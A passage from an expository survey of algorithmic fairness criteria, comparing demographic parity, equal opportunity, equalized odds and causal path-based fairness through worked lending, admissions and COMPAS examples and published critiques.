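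Dwork and colleagues use the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for a decision maker deliberately selecting unqualified members of a group to justify future discrimination against it. They also describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Poor selection can also happen without malice. Hardt and colleagues note that a model with little training data for one group may choose its members almost at random.

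One reply is that a decision maker who wants good results has no reason to behave like this. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) argues for choosing the most useful model among those that satisfy parity. In a simple selection problem, that model selects the best candidates from each group. This approach addresses carelessness, but it can't stop someone who wants the group to fail or supply missing training data.

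Räz replies that people can manipulate other criteria too, including equalized odds and predictive parity. For instance, a university could accept 40% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, but choose the strongest qualified men and the weakest qualified women. This would satisfy both equal opportunity and equalized odds, because the yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish between stronger and weaker qualified applicants.

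The alternative that Dwork and colleagues prefer, treating similar individuals similarly, has the same weakness. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, starts with a fair score and "folds" part of the scale. Folding the range from 60 to 70, for example, leaves scores below 60 unchanged, reverses the scores within the range (62 becomes 58 and 68 becomes 52), and lowers scores above 70 by 20 points. No two people's scores end up further apart than before, so the new score still treats similar people similarly. But if most members of one group scored between 60 and 70, the fold ranks the weaker of them above the stronger.

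Räz's reply shows that the objection is not unique to parity, but not that the criteria are equally vulnerable to it. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes parity as particularly easy to game, and the lottery supports this. A test for equal opportunity would detect the lottery if trustworthy labels existed for everyone, since the true positive rates are 100% for men and about 80% for women.

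Foulds and Pan respond that no single measure can rule out every kind of bad behaviour, and that an analyst who finds a problem can add another constraint. Dwork and colleagues propose such a combination, which they call "fair affirmative action". It requires parity between groups and similar treatment for similar people within each group, but relaxes the similar-treatment requirement between groups. A strong member of a disadvantaged group is then treated like a strong member of the other group, even if their scores differ. One rationale is that scores may not reflect potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

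They also show why similar treatment alone may not protect a group. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender could show a deliberately off-putting advertisement to everyone with a low score. The lender would be treating similar people alike, but the advertisement would drive away most of the minority and only a small part of the majority, which demographic parity would forbid.

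Parity between two groups can also hide unequal treatment within them, which Dwork and colleagues call *subset targeting*. If there are equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, a model that selects all the black men and white women but no one else selects half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. Analysts can check each combination of race and sex separately, but these groups are smaller.

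### The perfect predictor

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Foulds and Pan answer that this is intended. People who impose strict parity usually assume that the disparity comes mainly from unfair processes. If they are right, a model that reproduces the labels perfectly also reproduces the unfairness.

This answer assumes that the groups differ because of injustice, and Foulds and Pan advise against parity when the reasons are legitimate. Even an unjust cause may not be enough to justify parity. In the congenital disorder example, injustice caused the difference, but the perfect predictor was still the fairest choice.

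A developer can reduce the disparity between groups without eliminating it. In their own work, Foulds and Pan usually reduce it as far as they can while keeping accuracy at 95% or more of the unconstrained model's.

Often nobody knows whether a disparity is fair. Foulds and Pan argue that parity is then the safer default if the disparity is at least as likely to be unjust as not and the loss of accuracy is small. They reason that the advantaged group usually has more resources to absorb the harm of removing a fair disparity than the disadvantaged group has to absorb the harm of leaving an unfair one.

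This reasoning holds better for groups than for individuals. The person who loses a place may be poor even if their group is well off, an objection that Foulds and Pan attribute to opponents of affirmative action. The reasoning also assumes that parity favours the disadvantaged group, which it did not in the admissions example, and that a positive decision benefits the person who receives it.

### Equal rates among comparable people

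A decision maker may want equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect. *Conditional demographic parity* requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 1) for every value l,

where L is a factor that the decision maker accepts as a legitimate reason for unequal treatment.

The classic case comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973 its graduate programmes admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but more than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to the selective departments. Invented figures for two departments show how this can happen:

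| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department X | 48 of 80 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Department Y | 4 of 20 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| Both departments | 52 of 100 = 52% | 28 of 100 = 28% |

The university satisfies conditional parity, with department as the accepted factor, but violates ordinary parity by 24 percentage points. Suppose X has 60 places and Y has 20, and the university must fill them all. To admit 40 men and 40 women, it would have to accept every woman who applied to X and give every place in Y to a woman, rejecting all 20 men who applied there.

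Foulds and Pan recommend conditioning in cases like this and call the choice of department a confounder. Under the definitions in the first section it is a mediator, since a person's sex may influence which department they choose, but their choice cannot influence their sex. The distinction matters because conditioning on a mediator removes its contribution from the comparison. That may be acceptable if women chose Y because they preferred the subject. If teachers had steered them away from X, or the university gave Y fewer places because it attracted women, conditional parity would hide part of the unfairness, and the table would look the same as if women had simply preferred Y.

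Choosing the factor to condition on therefore requires a judgement about how group membership affects it and whether that influence is acceptable. Ordinary parity doesn't require this judgement. For example, a lender that conditioned on postcode could satisfy conditional parity while refusing loans to everyone in a mostly black neighbourhood.

If the accepted factor L is the label Y, conditional demographic parity becomes equalized odds. Requiring parity only among people with a positive label gives equal opportunity. Someone who prefers equal opportunity to demographic parity therefore accepts the recorded outcome as a legitimate reason for groups to have different selection rates.

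## The case for equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues base their case for equal opportunity on the fact that a perfect predictor always satisfies it but violates demographic parity when base rates differ. Developers already try to make models accurate, and as a model approaches perfect prediction, every group's true positive rate approaches 100%, so the gap between groups approaches zero.

Equal opportunity also discourages lenders from using group membership as a substitute for information about individuals. If repayment is less common in one group, a lender that knows little about individual applicants can improve its predictions by lowering the scores of everyone in that group. But this lowers the group's true positive rate, because the lender rejects more people who would repay. To satisfy the criterion without losing money, the lender needs information more directly related to repayment.

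### Who pays for uncertainty

No lender can tell exactly who will repay. A lender that cares only about profit refuses anyone whose repayment looks too doubtful, so much of the harm from its mistakes falls on people who would have repaid. If its information is worse for one group, it may refuse a larger share of that group's good payers. Small groups are especially at risk, because learning to predict their behaviour may not be worth the expense to the lender.

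Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity shifts the "burden of uncertainty" from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. A lender, for example, must approve the same share of good payers in each group. If it has trouble identifying them in one group, it has to approve more of that group's applicants and accept more defaults, so it loses money until its predictions improve. The lender, unlike the applicants, can improve those predictions by collecting better data.

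### Finding the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues propose leaving the model as it is and changing only the cut-offs. This requires each person's score and group, along with statistics on how scores relate to labels in each group.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups and knows which of them would have repaid, 800 in group 0 and 600 in group 1. Each repaid loan earns one unit of profit and each default loses four. For each group, the lender plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every possible score threshold. This gives the group's *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. The closer the curve comes to the top left corner, the better the score separates people who repay from people who default.

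The lender then picks a common true positive rate, which is a horizontal line across the graph. The line crosses each group's curve at one point, which gives the group's threshold. The lender calculates the profit at those thresholds, tries other common rates, and keeps the most profitable one.

| Common true positive rate | Group 0: threshold and false positive rate | Group 1: threshold and false positive rate | Profit (group 0 + group 1) |
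|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700, 5% | 640, 8% | 360 + 172 = 532 |
| 60% | 680, 8% | 610, 13% | 416 + 152 = 568 |
| 70% | 650, 14% | 580, 20% | 448 + 100 = 548 |
| 80% | 620, 25% | 550, 32% | 440 − 32 = 408 |

The best common rate here is 60%. Profit rises to a single peak and then falls, so a computer can find this rate without trying every one. It compares two rates, discards the range beyond the worse one, and repeats, a procedure called ternary search.

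Without a fairness constraint, the lender would use thresholds of 650 and 640, approving 70% of good payers in group 0 but only 50% in group 1. Its profit would be 448 + 172 = 620, so equal opportunity costs it 52 units, or about 8%.

Some good payers in group 0 also lose out. Raising their group's threshold from 650 to 680 shuts out 80 people who would have repaid, while lowering group 1's threshold lets in 60 who will. The lender could instead leave group 0's threshold alone and lower group 1's to 580, which would approve 70% of good payers in both groups. No good payer would then lose a loan, but profit would fall to 548. Both options satisfy equal opportunity, and a lender maximizing profit will choose the one that denies loans to the 80 good payers in group 0.

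### Why equalized odds may need a lottery

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the graph, not just at the same height. In the example, group 1's curve lies below group 0's, so no pair of useful thresholds puts them at the same point. The lender therefore has to sort group 0 less accurately than it could.

The most profitable solution has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 13% in both groups. Group 1 keeps its threshold of 610. In group 0, the lender approves everyone above 700, nobody below 610, and a random quarter of the people in between. Approving everyone above 610 would give group 0 a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 37%, and approving only a quarter of those below 700 lowers these to 60% and 13%. Two people in group 0 with the same score between 610 and 700 can therefore get different decisions.

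Equal opportunity avoids this because a horizontal line always crosses both curves if the curves have no gaps. A score with only a few levels leaves gaps, so even equal opportunity can then require some randomness.

The lottery doesn't help any good payers in this example, because the true positive rate is 60% in both groups with or without it. Nothing changes for group 1. The only effect is that ten more people in group 0 get loans and default on them, which lowers profit from 568 to 528. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making one side worse off without making the other better off.

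Allowing error rates to differ slightly between groups can remove the need for randomness. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) shows how to find the best thresholds for a given tolerance, and in its illustration five percentage points is enough. The same tolerance is enough for the lender, whose equal opportunity thresholds give false positive rates of 8% and 13%.

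### Whether adjusting afterwards is good enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that changing thresholds after training can work as well as designing a fair model from the start. If the score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of a positive label, given their features and group, then the best rule that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds uses only that score and the person's group. If the score is close to the best one, the adjusted rule is close to the best rule. With losses scaled from 0 to 1, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 × d, where d is the largest difference between the two scores' true or false positive rates at any threshold in any group.

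Hundreds of later papers proposed methods meant to improve on the threshold method. Cruz and Hardt tested several of them by training 11,000 models, mostly on US census survey data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to the threshold method because rival methods often started from better underlying models and could leave some gap in error rates, while the threshold method had to remove it completely.

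To make the models comparable, Cruz and Hardt first set each model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy, which undid any fairness constraint. They then took the most accurate of these models and adjusted its thresholds to meet equalized odds at different tolerances. On every dataset, this model matched or beat all the others at every tolerance, within the margin of error.

The experiments covered data in tables, not images or text. Cruz and Hardt also point out that their work adds nothing new on whether anyone should equalize error rates.

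### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues also used the 2003 TransUnion credit scores described earlier, which ranged from 300 to 850, to work out what each criterion would cost a lender. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

The lender in the study was hypothetical and broke even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. If a repaid loan earns g and a default loses l, a loan with repayment probability r is worth making when r × g > (1 − r) × l, or

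r > l / (g + l).

A break-even point of 82% means that a default costs about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns. The researchers chose this figure because lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, and that score corresponded to an 18% rate of default on any account.

| Constraint on the lender | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| None: the most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
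| Race-blind: one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter of what demographic parity did. Equalized odds cost much more than equal opportunity because the score predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for Asian, Hispanic or black borrowers. The lender could still use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity, but equalized odds required it to classify everyone as poorly as it classified the group for which the score worked worst. This also made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

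These percentages are not estimates of what a real bank would lose. The outcome was default on any account, but the 18% default rate at the cut-off corresponded to only about 2% on an individual new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it showed the difference between their two criteria more clearly. (It also has the advantage of covering people whom a particular lender refused, if they had credit elsewhere.)

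The profit model assumes that every repaid loan is equally profitable and every default equally costly, so it leaves out the size of the loan, the amount the lender recovers, and the option of charging riskier borrowers more interest instead of refusing them. It also holds the score fixed, which excludes the improvements in prediction that equal opportunity is supposed to encourage. Finally, it measures only the lender's profit, not how a loan or a default affects the borrower over time.

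### People labelled unqualified

Equal opportunity places no limit on how a decision maker treats people with a negative label. Suppose an employer hires every qualified applicant, and also hires unqualified applicants who have a relative in the company. Nearly all of these unqualified hires belong to one group. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so the employer satisfies equal opportunity despite the favouritism, but it violates equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates.

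Hardt and colleagues accept that their lending rule makes it easier for defaulters to get loans if they belong to a minority. In the invented example, the lender approves 13% of the people in group 1 who will default, compared with 8% in group 0. They defend the rule on the grounds that the lender pays for these errors and so has an incentive to reduce them by predicting better. Under equal opportunity, the cost of predicting a group badly is proportional to the group's size, so a lender may still decide that studying a very small group isn't worth the money. Equalized odds gives a much stronger incentive because the cost is not proportional to the group's size.

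Equal opportunity does not require equal error rates among unqualified applicants, and how much this matters depends on what those applicants are owed. An unqualified job applicant may have no complaint about being rejected, but can reasonably object if the employer overlooks the same failing in others. In lending, the unqualified borrowers who are approved may be the ones who need protection, because a default can leave them worse off than a refusal.

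### Different error rates under the same standard

Error rates can differ between groups even if the decision maker holds everyone to the same standard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes this its main objection to criteria that require equal error rates.

Suppose a lender accurately estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone with a chance of at least 80%. Group 0 has 50 applicants with a 90% chance and 50 with a 70% chance. Group 1 has 80 applicants with an 85% chance and 20 with a 60% chance. In each group, 80 of the 100 applicants are expected to repay. The lender approves 45 of those 80 in group 0 (56%) and 68 of the 80 in group 1 (85%). The two groups have the same base rate and face the same standard, but their true positive rates differ by 29 percentage points.

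The gap arises because the groups' chances are spread differently around the same average. A threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, but an error rate also averages over people far from the threshold, a problem economists call *infra-marginality*. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives a similar example with two hypothetical groups of defendants who have the same average risk. One group has more people at the high end, so a single threshold gives it higher detention and false positive rates.

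If base rates differ, the spread of risk has to differ too. Corbett-Davies and Goel give figures from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes 25% the right threshold for detention. Black defendants who would not reoffend are then more likely to be in jail than white defendants who would not. (In this example a "positive" is a detention, so equal false positive rates mean that the court releases the same share of non-reoffenders in each group. That is equal opportunity, with release as the favourable decision.)

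The least harmful way to equalize those rates is to detain white defendants above a risk of 17% and black defendants above 31%. The paper prints these thresholds the other way round, but it describes the standard for white defendants as too strict and the one for black defendants as too lenient, which makes sense only in this order. White defendants with a risk of 20% would go to jail although the benefit doesn't justify it. Black defendants with a risk of 30% would go free, and black communities would suffer more crime if most of the victims live there. Both groups could be better off with a single threshold.

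That conclusion assumes that rearrest is a good enough measure of crime and that detention harms everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify separate thresholds. They also accept that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

A defender of equal opportunity can reply that the spread of estimated risk depends on what the decision maker knows as well as on the people themselves. In the lending example, the lender gives half of group 0 a 70% chance of repaying because it cannot tell the 35 who will repay from the 15 who won't. Corbett-Davies and Goel judge the lender by what it could know when it decided, and by that standard it treated all 50 alike. Equal opportunity depends instead on who actually repays, and the 35 can object that they lost their loans because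 the lender's information was poor. Much of the disagreement is about which standard is the right basis for a complaint.

### Whether the criterion rewards better information

Hardt and colleagues claim that equalizing error rates encourages decision makers to collect better data on the groups they predict badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel dispute this because error rates can differ between groups even when predictions are about equally good for both. In the Broward County data, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants.

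They also show that less informative risk scores can close the gap in false positive rates. They grouped low-risk and high-risk black defendants together and gave everyone in the group its average score. As the group grew, fewer black defendants scored above the 25% threshold. The false positive rates became equal when the scores for black defendants were barely better than guessing, with a measure of their predictive power down from 76% to 57%. The black defendants who remained in jail were there by chance rather than because they were the riskiest.

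This shows that a gap in error rates is a poor measure of prediction quality. It doesn't refute the claim about incentives, because the court in the example keeps its threshold fixed. A decision maker who must satisfy equal opportunity but can choose the thresholds has no reason to discard information. Better information lowers the false positive rate at any given true positive rate, so it can only reduce the losses from complying. A lender that maximizes profit under the constraint therefore has an incentive to predict well, but a careless or cynical lender could pass the test by predicting badly.

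### Equal risk, unequal treatment

With separate thresholds, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. In the earlier lending example, the lender refuses someone in group 0 with a score of 670 and approves someone in group 1 with a score of 620.

But equal scores don't always mean equal risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that applied the same score threshold to everyone would jail some women who were less likely to reoffend than men it released. The objection to separate thresholds is more convincing if it says that people with equal risk, rather than equal scores, should be treated equally.

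*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) formalizes this version as an ideal called *single-threshold fairness*, in which the fair decision is to select everyone whose true probability of a positive outcome is above one fixed threshold. The paper measures how far a model's decisions depart from that ideal. In the lending example, the unconstrained thresholds of 650 and 640 both fall where the chance of repaying drops below 80%. Moving them to 680 and 610 changes the decision for 92 people in group 0 and 80 in group 1, together 8.6% of all applicants.

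Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that in some situations their adjustment amounts to a form of affirmative action. They justify it by noting that, under uncertainty, a score can be more strongly correlated with group membership than the outcome is. In the lending example, 80% of applicants in group 0 and 60% in group 1 would repay, a difference of 20 points. The unconstrained lender approves 59% of group 0 and 33% of group 1, a difference of 26 points, because its uncertainty makes the groups look less alike than they are.

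The adjustment more than corrects for this, since it brings the approval rates to 50% and 41%, a difference of only 8 points. Someone who believes that people with equal risk deserve equal treatment will still object to the adjustment.

### Whether it is equality of opportunity

The criterion shares its name with a much older ideal in political philosophy. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) examines how close the two are. It defines a person's advantage as u = a − d, where a is what the person actually receives and d is what they should receive given only the things for which society holds them responsible. In its version of Rawls's principle, people with the same d must have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their race, sex or other circumstances.

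If a is the prediction, this condition becomes equalized odds when d is the label and demographic parity when d is the same for everyone. Equalized odds therefore counts as equality of opportunity in this sense only if everyone with the same label is equally deserving. That is a strong assumption, because someone who defaults after gambling away the money has the same label as someone who defaults after a serious illness. Heidari and colleagues add that the label may reflect past injustice. They also point out that Hardt's group gave the name "equal opportunity" to a weaker criterion.

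Rawls was also concerned with childhood. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) summarizes his view as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects", which requires that people have access to the means to develop their talents from childhood onwards. According to the paper, computer scientists have reinterpreted this as a rule for judging a competition between adults. A bank could satisfy equal opportunity in a country where one group had no decent schools and few of its members could afford to repay a loan.

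The economist John Roemer proposed comparing each person's effort with that of others in the same circumstances. Heidari and colleagues give an example that measures effort by years of education, where Alice has five years, Anna three, Ben seven and Bob five. Under their version of Rawls's principle, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects because both have five years. Under Roemer's principle, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex.

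Roemer's approach can also lead to criteria other than equal opportunity. If the benefit is getting the job, and people at the same rank in each group must have the same chance of it, then averaging over all the ranks gives each group the same selection rate, which is demographic parity. Heidari and colleagues derive predictive parity from Roemer's approach by assuming instead that the prediction reflects what a person deserves and the label reflects what they receive.

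A narrower ideal, *formal equality of opportunity* or "careers open to talents", requires employers to assess applicants only on relevant qualifications. Heidari and colleagues describe it as forbidding direct use of race or sex, so separate thresholds for each group would violate it. The name "equal opportunity" therefore does little to justify the criterion. Its defenders have to argue that the outcome label is a fair measure of who deserves the decision, or that decision makers should bear the burden of their own uncertainty.

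### What the authors recommend

Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose reliable labels, and warn that the recorded outcome may be inaccurate or biased. Choosing reliable labels takes knowledge of the field. They note that training a model already depends on labels in the same way. But a lender that trusts its default records enough to train on them may still have grounds for refusing to test fairness with them. Records can be accurate enough to make a model profitable and still contain errors that fall mainly on one group, which would make the test misleading.

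Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity as a way to find possible problems that need a closer look, not as proof that a system is fair or unfair. Given the objection from risk distributions, that closer look should include the thresholds each group faces and how risk is spread within each group. Even then, the statistics may not show whether the system is fair, because Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that seem to differ in fairness but produce identical data on groups, labels and scores.

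## The case for judging causal pathways instead of rates

Demographic parity and equal opportunity both compare rates. A third position is that a decision's fairness depends on how group membership influences it, which can't be determined from rates alone. On this view, an analyst should trace each causal path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction and judge whether the influence along that path is acceptable.

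### Equal rates can hide a penalty

Suppose an employer interviews each applicant with probability

0.4 − 0.2A + 0.4W,

where W = 1 if the applicant holds a professional certificate and W = 0 otherwise. A quarter of group 0 and three-quarters of group 1 hold one.

| | No certificate | Certificate | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Group 1 | 20% | 60% | 50% |

Demographic parity holds exactly, but members of group 1 are 20 percentage points less likely to be selected than members of group 0 with the same qualifications. The penalty doesn't show in the overall rates because a larger share of group 1 holds the certificate, which raises the group's overall selection rate by the same amount.

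Whether equal opportunity reveals the penalty depends on how the certificate relates to ability. If the certificate holders are exactly the people who can do the job, the true positive rates are 80% and 60%, and the criterion is violated. If the certificate has nothing to do with ability, qualified people in both groups have a 50% chance of being selected, and the criterion is met.

Selection rates can also differ when group membership has no effect on selection. Suppose a foundation awards scholarships to 60% of applicants from the south of a country and 30% from the north, where it has less money to award. The two groups are religions, and people usually adopt the religion common where they were born. Southerners make up 80% of applicants in group 0 and 20% in group 1, so the selection rates are 54% and 36%. Changing an applicant's religion would not change their chances. Region is a confounder,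 since it influences both religion and selection.

This doesn't prove that the foundation is fair. It might have given the north less money because of the religion most people there practise. An analysis of how each applicant's own religion affects their chances would miss that.

### Two scenarios with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues gave the clearest argument for looking beyond rates by constructing two situations that produce the same data but seem to differ in fairness. Both involve two equally large groups, coded +1 and −1. In the first group, 88% of people have a positive label, such as repaying a loan, and in the second group 12% do.

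In one scenario, the lender knows each applicant's financial record and a feature that reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. The record depends on whether the applicant would repay, plus random noise, and is related to group membership only through repayment. The most accurate score adds a number for the applicant's group to the record, so it profiles applicants by raising or lowering their scores according to their group.

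In the other scenario, the lender knows only income. Income differs between the groups, and a person's chance of repaying depends on income alone. The most accurate score is income itself, and using it doesn't seem directly discriminatory.

An applicant from group +1 and an applicant from group −1 who both score 1 each have an 88% chance of repaying in either scenario. In the profiling scenario, the applicant from group +1 gets this score with a financial record of 0, while the applicant from group −1 needs a record of 2. In the income scenario, both have the same income.

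The most accurate score violates equalized odds in both scenarios, and the best correction in both is to subtract the group code. The two applicants then score 0 and 2. In the profiling scenario, this recovers their financial records. In the income scenario, it ranks one applicant above the other even though they have the same income and the same chance of repaying.

The joint statistics of group, label, original score and corrected score are identical in the two scenarios, so every criterion based only on them gives the same result in both. Seeing the features helps little, because either scenario could have produced a dataset in which income always equals the sum of the group code and the record.

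That is also a problem for causal criteria. An analyst who wants to treat the scenarios differently has to learn from some other source how income, records and repayment came about.

### Splitting the parity gap

If an analyst has a causal diagram, they can divide the gap in selection rates into parts. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use a formula that Zhang and Bareinboim published in 2018. It compares four selection rates, two of them hypothetical:

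| | Interviews | Scholarships |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | 50% | 54% |
| Group 0 if its members belonged to group 1 but kept their mediators | 30% | 54% |
| Group 0 if its members belonged to group 1 and their mediators changed too | 50% | 54% |
| Group 1 as it is | 50% | 36% |

The interview column assumes that group membership influences who gets a certificate, which makes the certificate a mediator. Writing r₁ to r₄ for the rates from top to bottom, the parts are:

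- *direct effect* = r₂ − r₁, the influence that doesn't pass through any mediator;
- *indirect effect* = r₂ − r₃, the influence through mediators;
- *spurious effect* = r₃ − r₄, the difference that comes from confounders.

The gap, group 1's rate minus group 0's, is then

gap = direct − indirect − spurious.

The formula subtracts the indirect and spurious effects because it measures them in the opposite direction. In the interview example, the gap is −20 − (−20) − 0 = 0. In the scholarship example, it is 0 − 0 − 18 = −18 points.

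Nobody can observe the middle two rates, but Plečko and Bareinboim show that an analyst can calculate them from ordinary data if two assumptions hold. Their diagram must sort the variables correctly into confounders, which group membership doesn't influence, and mediators, which it may influence. There must also be no hidden common causes of the kinds the diagram rules out.

### Deciding which paths to allow

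Splitting the gap doesn't settle which parts of it are unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim propose that society, or a court, decide that for each path. They borrow the term *business necessity* from discrimination law for the paths that a decision maker may use.

Earlier work on *path-specific fairness* required group membership to have no effect on the prediction along a forbidden path but did not limit its effect along an allowed path. Plečko and Bareinboim also require that, along an allowed path, group membership have the same effect on the prediction as on the label. If differences in schooling make one group 5 percentage points less likely to repay, and the lender may take schooling into account, those differences should lower the group's predicted repayment by exactly 5 percentage points.

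If no path is allowed, all three effects must be zero, which implies demographic parity. But a rule can satisfy demographic parity and still fail this stricter causal test, as the interview rule does, because its direct and indirect effects are not zero.

Plečko and Bareinboim argue that allowing every causal path leads to predictive parity. They prove that a score equal to the true probability of a positive label, given all the features, satisfies it. For causal diagrams without confounders, they also split the predictive parity gap into two terms. The first is the effect of group membership on the label among people with a given prediction, which the developer can't change. The second depends on the predictor and must cancel the first for parity to hold, so the predictor must reflect the effect that exists in the world.

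This end of the spectrum is less exact, because matching average effects does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 would repay a loan, and a lender approves those same percentages of each group by lottery. Group membership then has the same effect on approval as on repayment, but 50% of the approved people in group 0 would repay, compared with only 20% in group 1.

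Plečko and Bareinboim's spectrum runs from demographic parity to predictive parity, and equal opportunity is at neither end. If every path is allowed, the gap in selection rates must equal the gap in base rates. When base rates differ, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds can meet this requirement only if it is perfect, as the selection-rate identity implies. Equal opportunity does not constrain false positive rates, so an imperfect predictor can satisfy it and still match the gap in base rates, but the proposal does not require a predictor to satisfy equal opportunity. In the income scenario, the plain income score would be acceptable if the path through income were allowed, even though that score violates equalized odds.

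The proposal also changes what an auditor needs to know. Checking either a forbidden or an allowed path requires data on the confounders and mediators. The auditor needs labels only for an allowed path, where they have to compare the effect on the prediction with the effect on the label.

### The COMPAS analysis

Plečko and Bareinboim applied this method to COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where the label was reoffending within two years. They treated age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. They then imagined that a court allowed predictions to reflect differences in age and sex between racial groups, but not the direct or indirect effects of race.

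The table shows how much each part adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points. The signs of the indirect and spurious effects are reversed so that the parts add up to the gap. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS | Adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6.00 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Through offences and charge | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
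| Through age and sex | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |
| Sum | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

COMPAS fails the imagined court's test on both forbidden paths. On the allowed path, through age and sex, the effect on its predictions is not statistically different from the effect on recorded reoffending. The adjusted predictor, which Plečko and Bareinboim built by removing the forbidden effects, passes on all three paths.

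They conclude that COMPAS violates the legal doctrines of fairness, but that depends on a hypothetical court ruling that disallowed criminal history. If the court had allowed it, COMPAS would have had to match an indirect effect of 5.06 points instead of zero, and would have exceeded that by only 2.67 points. The finding about the direct effect is more robust. COMPAS would fail on the direct effect even if the court had allowed that path, because race has almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending. "Direct" here covers any effect that doesn't pass through the listed mediators, so it doesn't mean that COMPAS used race as an input.

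The label matters too. If police arrest non-white reoffenders more often than white ones, an allowed path carries that difference into the predictions.

Plečko and Bareinboim also built predictors under four rules, which allowed neither the confounders (age and sex) nor the mediators (criminal history), only the confounders, only the mediators, or both. Allowing neither produced the smallest gap in predictions and the largest departure from predictive parity, while allowing both produced the largest gap and the smallest departure. Accuracy rose as the predictors moved towards predictive parity. Allowing age and sex made little difference, so in practice the choice was mostly about whether to allow criminal history.

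### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if their group were different. To check this, an analyst infers the person's background traits from what is known about them, changes their group in the causal model, works out how their other features would have changed, and runs the predictor again.

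In principle, judging causal pathways protects individuals whom group criteria can overlook. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of the female university applicants who faced the most barriers.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They prove that the first implies the second, assuming that people's background traits are independent of their group. If changing someone's group never changes the prediction, and both groups have the same mix of background traits, then both groups must receive the same mix of predictions.

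The argument for the other direction starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treats its output as the background trait. This output is statistically independent of the group, as the argument requires of a background trait. A new predictor that repeats the trait is then counterfactually fair in the resulting causal model.

Silva (2024), one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He objects that the second proof treats a mathematical construct as a real cause. In the interview example, an applicant in group 0 with a certificate has an 80% chance of an interview. Had she belonged to group 1, her chance would have been at most 60%, with or without the certificate, so the rule is not counterfactually fair even though it satisfies demographic parity.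 Calling the interview decision a trait that group membership doesn't influence wouldn't change how the employer treats her.

The first implication fails when there are confounders. The scholarship rule is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, because changing an applicant's religion does not change the decision, but it violates demographic parity by 18 points.

Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the causal model, and say their result is about analysts who can choose their own. But an analyst who can choose any model can choose one that makes the test trivial to pass.

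Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three methods from the original counterfactual fairness paper with simple alternatives, one of which rescales each group's scores to have the same average and spread. Two of the alternatives did better on fairness, accuracy and computing time. Silva replies that the comparison misrepresents the original methods. For instance, Rosenblatt and Witter implemented one by only removing the sensitive attribute from the inputs, the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to improve on.

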